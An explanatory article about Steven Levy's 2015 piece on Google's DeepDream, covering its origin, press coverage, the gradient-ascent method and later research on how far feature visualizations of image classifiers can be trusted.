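# Steven Levy's 2015 article on Google's DeepDream and early attempts to see inside neural networks

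## The article and the events behind it

"Inside Deep Dreams: How Google Made Its Computers Go Crazy" is an article by the American technology journalist Steven Levy, published in the online magazine Backchannel in December 2015. It describes DeepDream, a method for changing a picture to strengthen whatever a neural network already detects in it, which Google engineers had made public that summer. For example, the program turned a photograph of clouds into a picture full of animals. Levy's interviewees included Alexander Mordvintsev, the engineer who devised the method, and Chris Olah, who helped present it to the public. The account below is based on Google's posts, later interviews with Mordvintsev and a historian's retelling, and does not draw on the text of Levy's article.

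Levy had spent much of his career at Wired before he moved to the publishing platform Medium in 2014 and started Backchannel there. The Computer History Museum's event notice *Medium's Evan Williams & Steven Levy in Conversation* (2015) quotes his plan for the magazine: "deeply reported, colorfully rendered stories in and around the tech explosion." Condé Nast, the owner of Wired, bought Backchannel in June 2016, and Levy returned to the company with it.

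### What an image classifier is

DeepDream needs an image classifier, a neural network trained on labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. The network consists of many simple units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Scientific American's *Teaching Machines to See* gives a simplified description in which the unit switches on if the sum is large enough and otherwise stays off. Most modern networks use a graded version, in which a negative sum gives zero and a positive sum passes through unchanged. The resulting number is the unit's activation.

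The units sit in layers. The first layer works on the colours of the pixels, and every later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) wrote in *Inceptionism* that the networks usually have 10 to 30 layers, and that units near the input respond to edges and corners, units in the middle to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and units near the end to whole buildings or trees. The networks are "convolutional", meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights to one patch of the picture after another, so a type of unit that responds to vertical edges does so wherever they appear. The last layer has one unit for each category and outputs a list of probabilities.

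Training sets the network's weights. They start as random numbers, so the first outputs are worthless. After each labelled picture, a procedure called back-propagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. Engineers repeat this over a million or more pictures, which became practical only when they began to use graphics chips built for video games. They then freeze the weights and run the network on new pictures.

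The pictures usually came from ImageNet, a collection that researchers built to cover most English nouns. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 labelled images in it as of August 2014, spread over 21,841 concepts. They ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories, using photographs from Flickr and other search engines. In 2012 the contest had a side event in which programs had to tell apart 120 breeds of dog, and dogs remained heavily represented in the main set, which goes a long way towards explaining what DeepDream's pictures look like. (Some writers on DeepDream call ImageNet a network. It is a set of pictures, and many different networks have learned from it.)

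One of these networks is GoogLeNet, which a team from Google, two American universities and the company Magic Leap built for the 2014 contest. Its design is called Inception. The code Google later released, which survives in copies such as notebook.community's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, loads a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. A second version was trained on Places, a collection of scenes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and produced many of the pictures with arches and towers.

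A classifier learns to tell a husky from a cheetah without anyone writing down the rule. Training produces weights, often ten million or more, and engineers can look up any of them, but a single weight has no meaning apart from the others it acts with. Engineers could measure how often a network was right and still be unable to say what in a photograph had led to the label. Mordvintsev and colleagues admitted at the start of their post that "we actually understand surprisingly little" of why some models work and others do not. Neural networks are commonly called a "black box", a phrase Spratt (2017) also uses in *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks*. Mordvintsev better described the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, as "transparent but very, very obscure."

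### The night of 18 May 2015

That remark comes from *DeepDream*, an article that the historian of science Arthur I. Miller adapted from his book on art and machines. Mordvintsev grew up in St Petersburg, took a master's degree in computer science there in 2010, and worked for a maker of marine-training simulators before a Google recruiter offered him a job in Zurich. He thought of himself as a computer vision specialist, but Google put him on SafeSearch, the team that keeps spam and pornography out of search results. The company let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on their own projects, and he used his to study what happens in hidden layers. Researchers at Oxford University had given him a lead by reconstructing a blurry version of a picture from the information a hidden layer held about it.

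In Miller's account of the breakthrough, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on 18 May, sure that he had heard a noise. He ran to check the terrace door for an intruder, but it was locked. Standing in his living room, he suddenly saw how to do what he had been trying to do, and he sat down to program it. He tested the program on part of a picture of a cat and a beagle, using only the part with the cat. In the resulting image, the cat had two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and canine features all over its body, and a couple of spiders appeared in the background. He stayed up until 2 a.m. writing a report and posted several pictures on an internal Google site. It was late afternoon in California, and the pictures spread quickly through the company's headquarters.

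Mordvintsev gave a different account to the art writer Jason Bailey, who quoted him in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (2019) on the site Artnome. In this version, he woke from a nightmare and decided at 2 a.m. to try an experiment he had had in mind "for quite a while". He wanted to make a network add detail to a photograph, a task known as super-resolution. Details did appear, he said, "but not the ones I expected."

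The two versions are partly compatible. A nightmare could have left Mordvintsev convinced that someone was in the house, though this is in neither account. His long-running project was to understand hidden layers, and trying to sharpen a photograph with a classifier could easily have been one experiment within it; he told Bailey that it "all started as research". The versions differ on how much of the discovery he intended. Miller describes him seeing the answer and typing it in, whereas Mordvintsev describes getting a result he hadn't been trying for.

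Miller writes that the work ended at 2 a.m., but Mordvintsev says it started then. In *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, Kate Vass Galerie, a Zurich gallery that sells his early prints, also writes that he woke from a nightmare at 2 a.m., but the article follows Bailey's interview so closely elsewhere that it is hardly independent evidence. Mordvintsev's own words deserve more weight on this point than Miller's paraphrase, though both accounts rest on his memory, some years later, of a night when he had been woken from sleep.

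The date is also uncertain. At 2 a.m. on 18 May in Zurich, it was 5 p.m. on Sunday 17 May in California. The hour agrees with Miller's "late afternoon", but a Sunday is an odd time for headquarters to be "in full swing". The night from Monday to Tuesday would fit a busy office better and is consistent with the gallery's wording, "late on the night of May 18", though colleagues could have looked at an internal site from home on Sunday. Mordvintsev keeps the 18th as the anniversary. The art platform Verse lists a picture he rendered on 18 May 2021 to mark six years since DeepDream's creation.

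Bailey also reproduces a picture called *Custard Apple*, dated 16 May 2015, two days before the night of 18 May. Kate Vass Galerie's page of Mordvintsev's works, *Alexander Mordvintsev*, calls it one of the first DeepDream images. Either the date is wrong, or people have used the name loosely for slightly earlier work, or some form of the method was already running by the 16th. The same page supports a gradual history, tracing DeepDream to "a series of experiments", the earlier ones on AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The gallery's notice of a prize he won, *Alexander Mordvintsev wins the Swiss AI Award 2025* (2025), also shows a picture from April 2015 titled *Just before DeepDream: fractalization #3*. Several weeks of trials seem to have succeeded on the night of 18 May, but without the code's history or the internal post, nobody can say exactly which step he took that night.

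The accounts also disagree about the starting picture. According to the gallery, Mordvintsev put in the whole of a computer wallpaper showing a beagle and a kitten on tree stumps, but according to Miller, he put in only the cat. If the beagle was in the input, it is an obvious origin for some of the dog in the output; otherwise, all of the dog came from what the network had learned in training.

### From a leaked picture to public code

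The public first saw a DeepDream image in the first half of June 2015, before they knew the program's name or author. It appeared on Reddit with the caption "this image was created by a computer on its own" and showed a squirrel-like creature covered in eyes, mixed up with slugs, dogs and tiny horse legs, against houses and streets that repeated at smaller and smaller scales. VICE's *Was This Psychedelic Image Made by Man or Machine* described the argument that followed. Some Reddit users thought it was a hoax by a human artist, while others recognised the repetition as typical of an algorithm and posted research papers to prove it. Matt LePage, a visual psychologist VICE consulted, came close to the truth when he suggested that someone had run the recognition process "in the opposite direction". An unnamed inside source was less accurate, describing a joke project by a single engineer whose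 algorithm replaced human features with animal ones, which DeepDream does not do.

According to the blog post *Inceptionism and learning envy*, copies circulated on other networks, credited to "a friend working on AI". The artist Mario Klingemann later told Bailey that he still remembered the strange creature and had known at once that "something very different was coming our way."

Google published an explanation on its research blog within days. Mordvintsev wrote the post with Olah, then an intern, and Mike Tyka, another software engineer. It is now dated 18 June, but Scientific American and others give 17 June. Time zones probably account for the difference, since people were already discussing the post in the MetaFilter thread *Teaching the machine to hallucinate* (2015) shortly after 11 p.m. on the 17th. One of them had seen the squirrel image on Facebook a few days earlier and had doubted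 that a neural network made it, because it looked so much like the effects of hallucinogenic mushrooms.

The three engineers presented their pictures as a way to check what a network had learned, and wondered only at the end whether artists might use them. They named the technique Inceptionism after the network design.

The name DeepDream appeared two weeks later, on 1 July, when the same three engineers released their code in a second post, *DeepDream*. The code came as a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code a reader can run. Users could supply a picture, choose which layer to strengthen, and set the number of repetitions and the amount of zoom. The engineers asked people to tag the results #deepdream. Running the notebook took some skill (Klingemann found installing Caffe, the software it depended on, "very painful"), but websites soon ran the program for everyone else.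 KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described one that let users choose how long the program would run, either "a nap" or "a night's sleep". By then the June post had 2,324 comments.

Bailey, who used an app to turn a photograph of his wife into a gremlin, remembers the craze lasting "a month or so" before the style became kitsch. It lasted longer among artists. In Google's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka named Memo Akten, Kyle McDonald and Gene Kogan among those who began experimenting as soon as the code was released. In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, Mordvintsev called his own contribution "quite small" and said that he had put ideas already proven among vision researchers into a form the public could use.

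### "Dreams" in the press

Reporters were already using the word "dream" before Google released the code. Gizmodo's *Artificial Neural Networks Can Day Dream* appeared the day after the June post and ended with "Dreams created entirely by artificial neural networks." Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like* told readers that Google's servers apparently "dream as well". The Christian Science Monitor's *Google builds neural network, makes it hallucinate* used a related word and gave a fairly careful description of the feedback loop. Specialists used the language of dreams too. The neuroscientist who soberly explained classifiers for Scientific American ended one paragraph with "Deep networks go to sleep and dream. It's magical."

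Freddie deBoer, an academic and writer, criticized this in *Google Deep Dream*, an essay published in Full Stop by late September 2015. After reading social media posts and thousands of comments, he reported that many people believed Google had built an AI that thought like a human and had dreams as part of something like conscious experience, and that software was collecting pictures from those dreams. The comparison with LSD had persuaded some people that the images came from an altered consciousness, but deBoer pointed out that they came from no consciousness at all. He described DeepDream as "a very complex and interesting image filter".

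DeBoer did not think the journalists were ignorant. Gizmodo's writers often showed in the comments that they understood the technology, and he praised most of a Washington Post article by Jeff Guo, although its opening described researchers asking the network "to daydream a little". His concern was that most readers see only the headline and the first lines, and publishers paid for advertising by the view have every reason to put the most exciting words there. His evidence about what the public believed is informal, since he read comments but did not count them. His quotations from the press are easy to verify.

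He is less convincing on Google's share of the blame. He wrote that the company had "kept the wraps pretty tight" on the process, but his essay mentions an article from August, when the working code had already been public for a month. He also wrote that the program drew on Google's vast stock of images, but the released version used a network trained on ImageNet and did not look up stored pictures. The metaphor came from Mordvintsev and colleagues, not the press. They had captioned a set of pictures "Neural net 'dreams'", and two weeks later they used the word in the product's name without the inner quotation marks. Spratt, an art historian, attributes the habit to computer scientists, who in her view often use human metaphors that mislead people about what machines do.

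DeBoer also writes in his essay that a friend, a science journalist, told him Google was refusing all interviews about the project. Watters (2015), in *Tech Journalism*, used this second-hand account to help explain the coverage, arguing that writers with no briefing, little technical training and only a short blog post to work from relied on metaphor. Mordvintsev's recollection is consistent with this. He told Bailey that he should probably have taken part in the public discussion at the time, but had been more interested in going deeper into the research. By December, when Levy's article appeared, he and Olah had both spoken to a reporter.

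## How DeepDream makes a picture

Training an image classifier changes the network's weights, whereas DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. Back-propagation, which training uses to measure how much each weight contributed to an error, can also measure how much each pixel contributes to a unit's activation. A program can then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, run the network on the altered picture, and repeat. Researchers were using this procedure, called gradient ascent, on pictures years before Mordvintsev's work on the night of 18 May.

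### Earlier ways of optimizing a picture

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the technique the name activation maximization. They wanted to know what units beyond the first layer respond to. One option was to search the data for the pictures that activated a unit most, but then they would have had to decide how many pictures to keep and what those pictures had in common. They looked for the best possible input instead. If h(x) is a unit's activation for the picture x, the task is to find

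x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, a program could often raise the activation just by making every pixel value larger.

The networks in these experiments were small. Some had learned from 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, others from 12×12 patches of photographs. For each unit, Erhan and colleagues started from nine random sets of pixels and adjusted each set until the unit's activation had almost stopped rising. To their surprise, most of the starts led to roughly the same pattern, although the activation isn't mathematically guaranteed to have a single peak. Some of the patterns for third-layer units looked like rough digits. On 20×20 patches, the starts no longer led to such similar patterns. They doubted that the method would work on large images, though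 they thought convolutional networks might make it possible.

Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) at Oxford University showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that it did work on a large convolutional classifier. They took a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and adjusted a picture x to maximize S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the network's score for a category and λ sets the weight of the second term. They used the raw score rather than the final probability, because a program can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of other categories. The resulting pictures were recognizable, although each tended to combine several views of the object. The basic rule has not changed since. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives it as x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where f is the activation and η the step size, again with the network's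 weights frozen.

A second Oxford paper measured how much of a photograph survives in each layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran a photograph x₀ through a classifier and recorded the activations Φ(x₀) at one layer. They then looked for a new picture x that would produce nearly the same activations, by minimizing

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x).

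The search began from random noise, so anything recognizable in the result had to come from the recorded activations or from R, a term that favours natural-looking pictures. They repeated this at 20 successive stages of the network for 100 photographs. They recovered nearly photographic copies from the convolutional layers, though these grew fuzzier with depth. Images recovered from the last layers had the right parts in the wrong arrangement. A photograph of a flamingo, for example, produced several flamingos or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes.

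Miller is probably referring to these papers when he credits an Oxford team with putting Mordvintsev on the right track, but he misdescribes their method. He says that the Oxford researchers adjusted the connections between neurons, and that Mordvintsev's "great idea" was to keep the connections fixed and let the image change. In both papers, only the image changes. Simonyan and colleagues state that the weights are "fixed to those found during the training stage", and Mahendran and Vedaldi minimize a quantity in which the picture x is the only variable. Erhan and colleagues had also held the weights fixed in 2009.

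Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted a picture that reproduced a layer's activations, while Mordvintsev designed DeepDream to make them larger and started from a photograph instead of noise. Even this change of goal was small, since Mahendran and Vedaldi had pointed out that their formula could also strengthen chosen neurons.

### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

Raising an activation is much easier than producing a picture that a person can recognize. In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues describe starting from random noise and adjusting it towards what the network would label a banana, which they admit "doesn't work very well" by itself. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, likewise finds that optimization without constraints often produces images nobody can interpret.

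The network learned only from photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the score for "banana" can also be very high for arrangements that look like static on an old television. Gradient ascent adjusts each pixel according to its own effect on the score, and nothing in the calculation favours smooth surfaces or continuous outlines, so the result is usually static.

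Mahendran and Vedaldi demonstrated this by making λ much smaller. The search still found pictures whose activations at that layer matched the photograph's very accurately, but the pictures looked like static and barely resembled a natural image.

A regularizer narrows the search to pictures that look more natural. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives the general form as maximizing the activation minus a penalty, Φ(x) − R(x). The simplest penalty is the λ‖x‖² of Simonyan and colleagues, which discourages extreme pixel values but stays the same if the pixels are shuffled. Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred total variation, which takes the difference between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, squares these differences, and adds them up over the whole picture. Speckle therefore increases the penalty a great deal, while areas of uniform colour add nothing to it.

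The penalty also applies to real outlines, so the pictures look washed out. Its best strength depended on the layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi set λ a hundred times as high for the deepest layers as for the earliest ones, where a strong penalty only made the copy worse. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), published the same month as Google's first post, combined several new regularizers to get clearer pictures. A regularizer is a researcher's choice about what pictures should look like, so an optimized banana looks like a banana partly because of the penalty. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that this choice is already an act of interpretation.

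### What the released code does

Google's DeepDream notebook has no penalty term at all. In the copy at notebook.community, the function that changes the picture is only about 15 lines long. It runs the picture forward to a chosen layer and stops there, so the later layers, including the one that names objects, play no part. The default is a layer roughly halfway through GoogLeNet. If a₁, …, aₙ are all the activations in that layer, the quantity to increase is

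L = ½(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

The derivative of L with respect to any activation aᵢ is aᵢ itself. The code therefore copies the activations into the place where back-propagation expects to find a gradient, and back-propagation carries them down to the pixels. For a pixel p, the result is the sum over all units of aᵢ × ∂aᵢ/∂p. (The notebook's text describes the goal as maximizing the norm of the activations, which is the square root of their summed squares. Its gradient points in the same direction, and because the code rescales every step, the two goals give the same picture.)

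In this sum, each unit's effect on the pixels is multiplied by its current activation, so units that already respond strongly to the photograph dominate the change, and a unit at zero contributes nothing. In Erhan and colleagues' version of activation maximization, a researcher picks the unit in advance, whereas in DeepDream a person picks only the layer, and the photograph determines which of its units affect the picture most. Mordvintsev and colleagues described this as telling the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!"

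A toy example shows how a small initial difference grows. Suppose a picture has two pixels, x and y, and a layer has two detectors, a = 2x and b = y. Both pixels start at 1, so a = 2 and b = 1. The goal is to increase ½(a² + b²) = ½(4x² + y²), whose gradient is (4x, y). With a step of 0.1, x rises from 1 to 1.4 and y from 1 to 1.1. The activations are now a = 2.8 and b = 1.1, and the next step starts from there.

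| Steps taken | a | b | a ÷ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 1.21 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 57.9 | 2.59 | 22.3 |

Every step multiplies *a* by 1.4 and *b* by only 1.1. If a cloud looks slightly more like a bird than like anything else, a bird detector corresponds to *a*. This simple example omits DeepDream's step normalization, which keeps the average change to the picture the same at every step. With normalization, the activations would climb steadily instead of compounding, though *a* would still grow faster than *b*. The example also gives each detector its own pixel. In a real network, thousands of units share pixels, so a growing bird can cover whatever else the cloud resembled.

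The notebook lists three tricks its programmers found useful for getting good images. One is to shift the picture randomly before each step, by up to 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and shift it back afterwards. Pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Classifiers sample a picture on a fixed grid, and Mahendran and Vedaldi had seen spikes in their reconstructions exactly at the sampling points. With random shifts, the grid falls on different pixels each time, so only patterns that raise the activations in many positions can build up. The shifts therefore act partly as a regularizer.

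Another trick is to normalize each step by scaling the gradient so that its mean absolute value is 1.5. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, colour values then change by an average of 1.5 per step, whichever layer the user has chosen, and by an average of at most 15 over ten steps. The code also clips any value that leaves the scale.

The remaining trick, working at several sizes, has the most visible effect. Each unit takes its input from a patch of the picture with a fixed width in pixels. In the network Mahendran and Vedaldi studied, which was older than GoogLeNet, the patch was 11 pixels wide for the first layer and 163 for the fifth convolutional layer. A 163-pixel patch covers 44% of the width of a picture 373 pixels wide, but only 16% of one 1,024 pixels wide. The same units therefore produce large shapes in a shrunken photograph and small ones in the full-sized original.

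### From clouds to animals

The notebook's example is a photograph of a cloudy sky, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high. The code first makes three smaller copies of 731×411, 522×294 and about 373×210 pixels, dividing the width and height by 1.4 each time. The code labels these sizes "octaves", although an octave in music is a doubling and it takes two of these steps to nearly double the width and height.

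The code starts with the smallest copy of the photograph. It takes ten steps of gradient ascent, then subtracts the original small copy from the result to isolate the added detail. It enlarges this detail by a factor of 1.4, adds it to the 522×294 copy and takes ten more steps. It does the same at 731×411 and at full size, for a total of 40 steps. Because the code enlarges only the added detail, the photograph underneath stays sharp. Enlarging the whole altered picture would have been simpler, but the clouds would have become blurrier each time.

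Suppose the first ten steps turn part of a cloud into a blurred bird 100 pixels wide. When the picture reaches full size, the bird is about 274 pixels wide, and a patch that once covered the whole bird now covers only a wing or a head. Later steps add detail to these parts, and sometimes a new animal inside one of them. Miller attributes the mix of large and small cat-like creatures in Mordvintsev's first pictures to this use of several scales.

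The kind of picture depends on the layer. The notebook runs the same sky again with an earlier layer, whose units respond to edges and textures, and the result has brushstrokes and no animals. Its text compares the effect to impressionist painting. The picture also depends on the photograph, because the sum over units gives most weight to those the photograph already activates. Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed that horizon lines tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and that birds and insects appeared in pictures of leaves.

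These settings can be adjusted to taste. Google archived its code repository in December 2023, but the programming library Keras still offers a version of the method. That version uses three image sizes instead of four, with the same ratio of 1.4 between sizes, takes 20 steps at each, and strengthens four layers at once.

The notebook ends with a loop that can run for ever. It enlarges the finished picture by about 5% around the centre, trims it to its old size and uses it as the next starting point. The supplied code does this for 100 frames, with another 40 steps for each frame. After 14 frames only about half of the original width is left, and the last frame comes from a patch of sky roughly six pixels wide. By then the photograph is irrelevant, and random noise would work equally well as a starting point. According to the notebook, some patterns come up more often than others, "suggestive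 of basins of attraction", which means that many different starting pictures drift towards the same few results.

### Why there are so many dogs

With the default layer and the ImageNet network, those recurring patterns are often animals, especially dogs. Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed this to their network being "trained mostly on images of animals", which is an exaggeration for the network in the released code. Animals made up at most about 40% of its training pictures. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) counts 398 animal categories among the 1,000 in the ImageNet contest, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the contest's training set had 1,281,167 pictures, with at most 1,300 in any category.

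Sources differ slightly on the number of dog breeds. Miller gives 118, and Russakovsky and colleagues give 120. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives exactly 118 and excludes wolves, foxes and wild dogs, so 118 is the safer figure for domestic breeds. The figure of 120 may include a few wild dogs, or may come from the 2012 dog-breed side event. Either way, dogs fill about 12% of the categories. The share is this large because the organizers replaced 90 other categories with dog breeds in 2012 to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. Before that, the list can have had only about 30 breeds.

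The 2020 essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* attributes the dogs mainly to their frequency in training. Frequency must matter, because the essay shows that the same method produces other structures when run on networks trained on places or cars. People are rare in DeepDream's pictures, and the contest had only three categories for them, including "scuba diver". But frequency doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the dogs' 12% share is far from a majority, and household objects seldom appear although the contest had many categories of them.

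The essay suggests that objects such as saxophones and umbrellas are missing because they have little in common, whereas all birds have eyes and beaks. This also helps to explain the dogs, which share eyes, muzzles and fur. A network that must tell 118 breeds apart probably needs many units that respond to small variations in these parts. Some of those units will respond faintly to almost any dark round spot or furry texture, and DeepDream strengthens those responses. A cleaner test would be to train GoogLeNet on the 2011 list, which has about 30 breeds, and see whether fewer dogs appear. If the explanation is right, the cat in Mordvintsev's first picture could have grown canine features even without a beagle in the input, since cats also have eyes and fur.

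## What the pictures show about a network, and how far to trust them

Google's best early evidence that these pictures could be useful was an image of dumbbells. In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized an image for a classifier's "dumbbell" category, as they had for bananas. Dumbbells appeared, but with muscular arms. The three engineers concluded that the network had not separated the object from its usual setting, and guessed that its training pictures had never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

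The starting noise contained no arm, so arm-like shapes presumably grew because they raised the "dumbbell" score. A network with this fault could easily score well on accuracy if the test photographs also show weightlifters. The fault would appear only when somebody submitted a photograph of dumbbells on a rack. An engineer who has seen the optimized picture knows to add such photographs to the training set. Mordvintsev and colleagues recommended the technique for correcting "training mishaps" of this kind, although their post does not describe retraining the network.

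However, a single picture doesn't show how much the network relies on the arm to recognize a dumbbell. Gradient ascent keeps any change that raises the score, so an arm can appear even if it adds very little. The network might still correctly label a dumbbell on the floor, and it might or might not label a bare arm as a dumbbell. An engineer could find out by running the network on photographs of dumbbells alone and of arms alone, and by searching the training set for dumbbells without arms. The post reports none of these checks.

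### Neurons, channels and layers

Olah and Mordvintsev returned to the subject with Ludwig Schubert in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which used GoogLeNet to show how much a picture depends on which activations the program raises. In a convolutional layer, the activations fill a three-dimensional grid. Two dimensions give the position in the picture, and the third gives the channel, meaning one set of weights that the layer applies at every position.

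Raising a single neuron's activation produces a picture of what it responds to at one position. Raising a whole channel lets the same pattern appear wherever it fits, and Olah and colleagues made most of their images this way. DeepDream strengthens all the channels in a layer at once, which gives an impression of the layer but does not show which channel produced a given eye or beak. Raising the score for a class, as in the dumbbell example, shows what the whole network uses as evidence for a label.

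Like Erhan and colleagues before them, Olah and colleagues preferred optimization to a search for the photographs that activate a unit most. They reasoned that photographs mix the cause of an activation with whatever usually accompanies it. The photographs that most activate an eye detector will mostly contain whole faces, so a person cannot easily tell whether it responds to eyes or to faces. Optimization is also more flexible, since researchers can use it to make a picture that activates two neurons together or to watch how a feature changes as the network trains.

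A weakness of optimization is that it usually gives only one extreme example of what activates a channel. For one channel in the middle of GoogLeNet, it produced a picture with two eyes and downward-curving edges, from which a viewer would reasonably have concluded that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several pictures together, adding a term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all showed fur. The photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed that it responded to fur, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

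The correction depended on both methods. Olah and colleagues warn that pushing the pictures to differ from one another can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, so the varied pictures alone would not have been enough to support it. The spoon was better evidence because it activated the channel without being a dog. They also write that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and needs to be used with other tools.

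### A feather detector that displays a donut

In the fur example, the first picture was incomplete but still related to what the channel did. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that a picture can be completely unrelated to what a unit does. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs, but optimizing an image for it produces a picture of a donut.

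The circuit has six units. It uses the network's existing feather unit F and donut unit D, and adds a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by optimization. Two further units, B and C, act as gates, and the deceptive unit A adds their outputs:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. The table uses invented activations and k = 100.

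| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of a donut | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimized image, early | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimized image, late | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Unit A copies the feather unit's output on photographs and the donut unit's output during optimization, so gradient ascent can raise A only by making the image more like a donut. The classifier can easily tell the two cases apart because the optimized image starts as noise and never comes to resemble a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time on images it had not seen.

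Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer its own copy of the circuit, so that each category displayed the picture belonging to another. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first guess is right, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small change to the circuit, they made units display the *Mona Lisa*. Their second method needs no classifier. It adds filters that stay inactive on photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that optimized images reach. In another network, ResNet-50, these filters gave all 512 units of a layer almost the same picture and left the accuracy unchanged.

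Only someone who controls the network can do this, and Geirhos and colleagues thought the situation might rarely arise. But it means regulators cannot rely on such pictures for one proposed use, inspecting a network that a company has trained and may want to disguise.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet, and this test matters more for ordinary research. If an optimized image of a cat shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations in each layer using rank correlation, which measures whether two inputs put the units in a similar order from weakest to strongest. They set the scale so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

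The optimized images scored close to 0 for similarity through the first two-thirds of the layers. In many of those layers, an optimized cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third, and other measures of it gave the same result. The low similarity extended into layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Some difference in the early layers alone would be harmless, since a picture can have odd colours and textures and still contain the right parts. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the images reach a high score by a different path from photographs and do not explain how the network processes photographs.

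That conclusion applies most directly to pictures of whole categories, such as the dumbbells. The check covered only last-layer units. It did not include pictures of channels in the middle of the network, like the fur detector, or DeepDream's altered photographs, which start much closer to natural images.

The paper also includes a theoretical analysis of what someone can deduce from the pictures that produce a unit's lowest and highest outputs. Suppose a picture has one pixel, with brightness x from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit outputs 0 until x = 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both units output 0 for black and 1 for white, so a researcher who sees only those two pictures cannot tell the units apart. But for mid-grey, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Any single prediction for mid-grey must be wrong by at least 0.5 for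 one of them, and someone who had seen no pictures could do as well by always guessing 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same problem affects neural networks in general, even if the researcher knows that the function never falls as its inputs rise. Knowing a function's extremes guarantees accurate predictions only if the function is very simple, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. The theorem also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, because they are extremes too. It concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show how often the pictures mislead people about networks that nobody has rigged.

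Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for examining what hidden layers represent, but they recommend it for exploration, not confirmation, and always together with other methods. The dumbbell picture fits this advice well because it suggested a fault that engineers could then check for with photographs.

Others have tried to make pictures that look more like photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that optimized images activate a feature strongly but look unnatural, while a search through photographs can find only what the collection contains. They sample pictures with a probability proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is how likely the picture x is among natural images and s(x) is the feature's activation. If β is 0, the results are ordinary pictures, and a larger β favours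 pictures that activate the feature more. In practice an image generator supplies p(x). Olah and colleagues had already pointed out that when a generator helps make the picture, a viewer may not know whether a detail came from it or from the network under study.

### Tests with people

If the pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

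The images made by Olah and colleagues' method were clearly informative, and the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time when using them. With photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, participants were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs also worked better in a second experiment with 23 people, which found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

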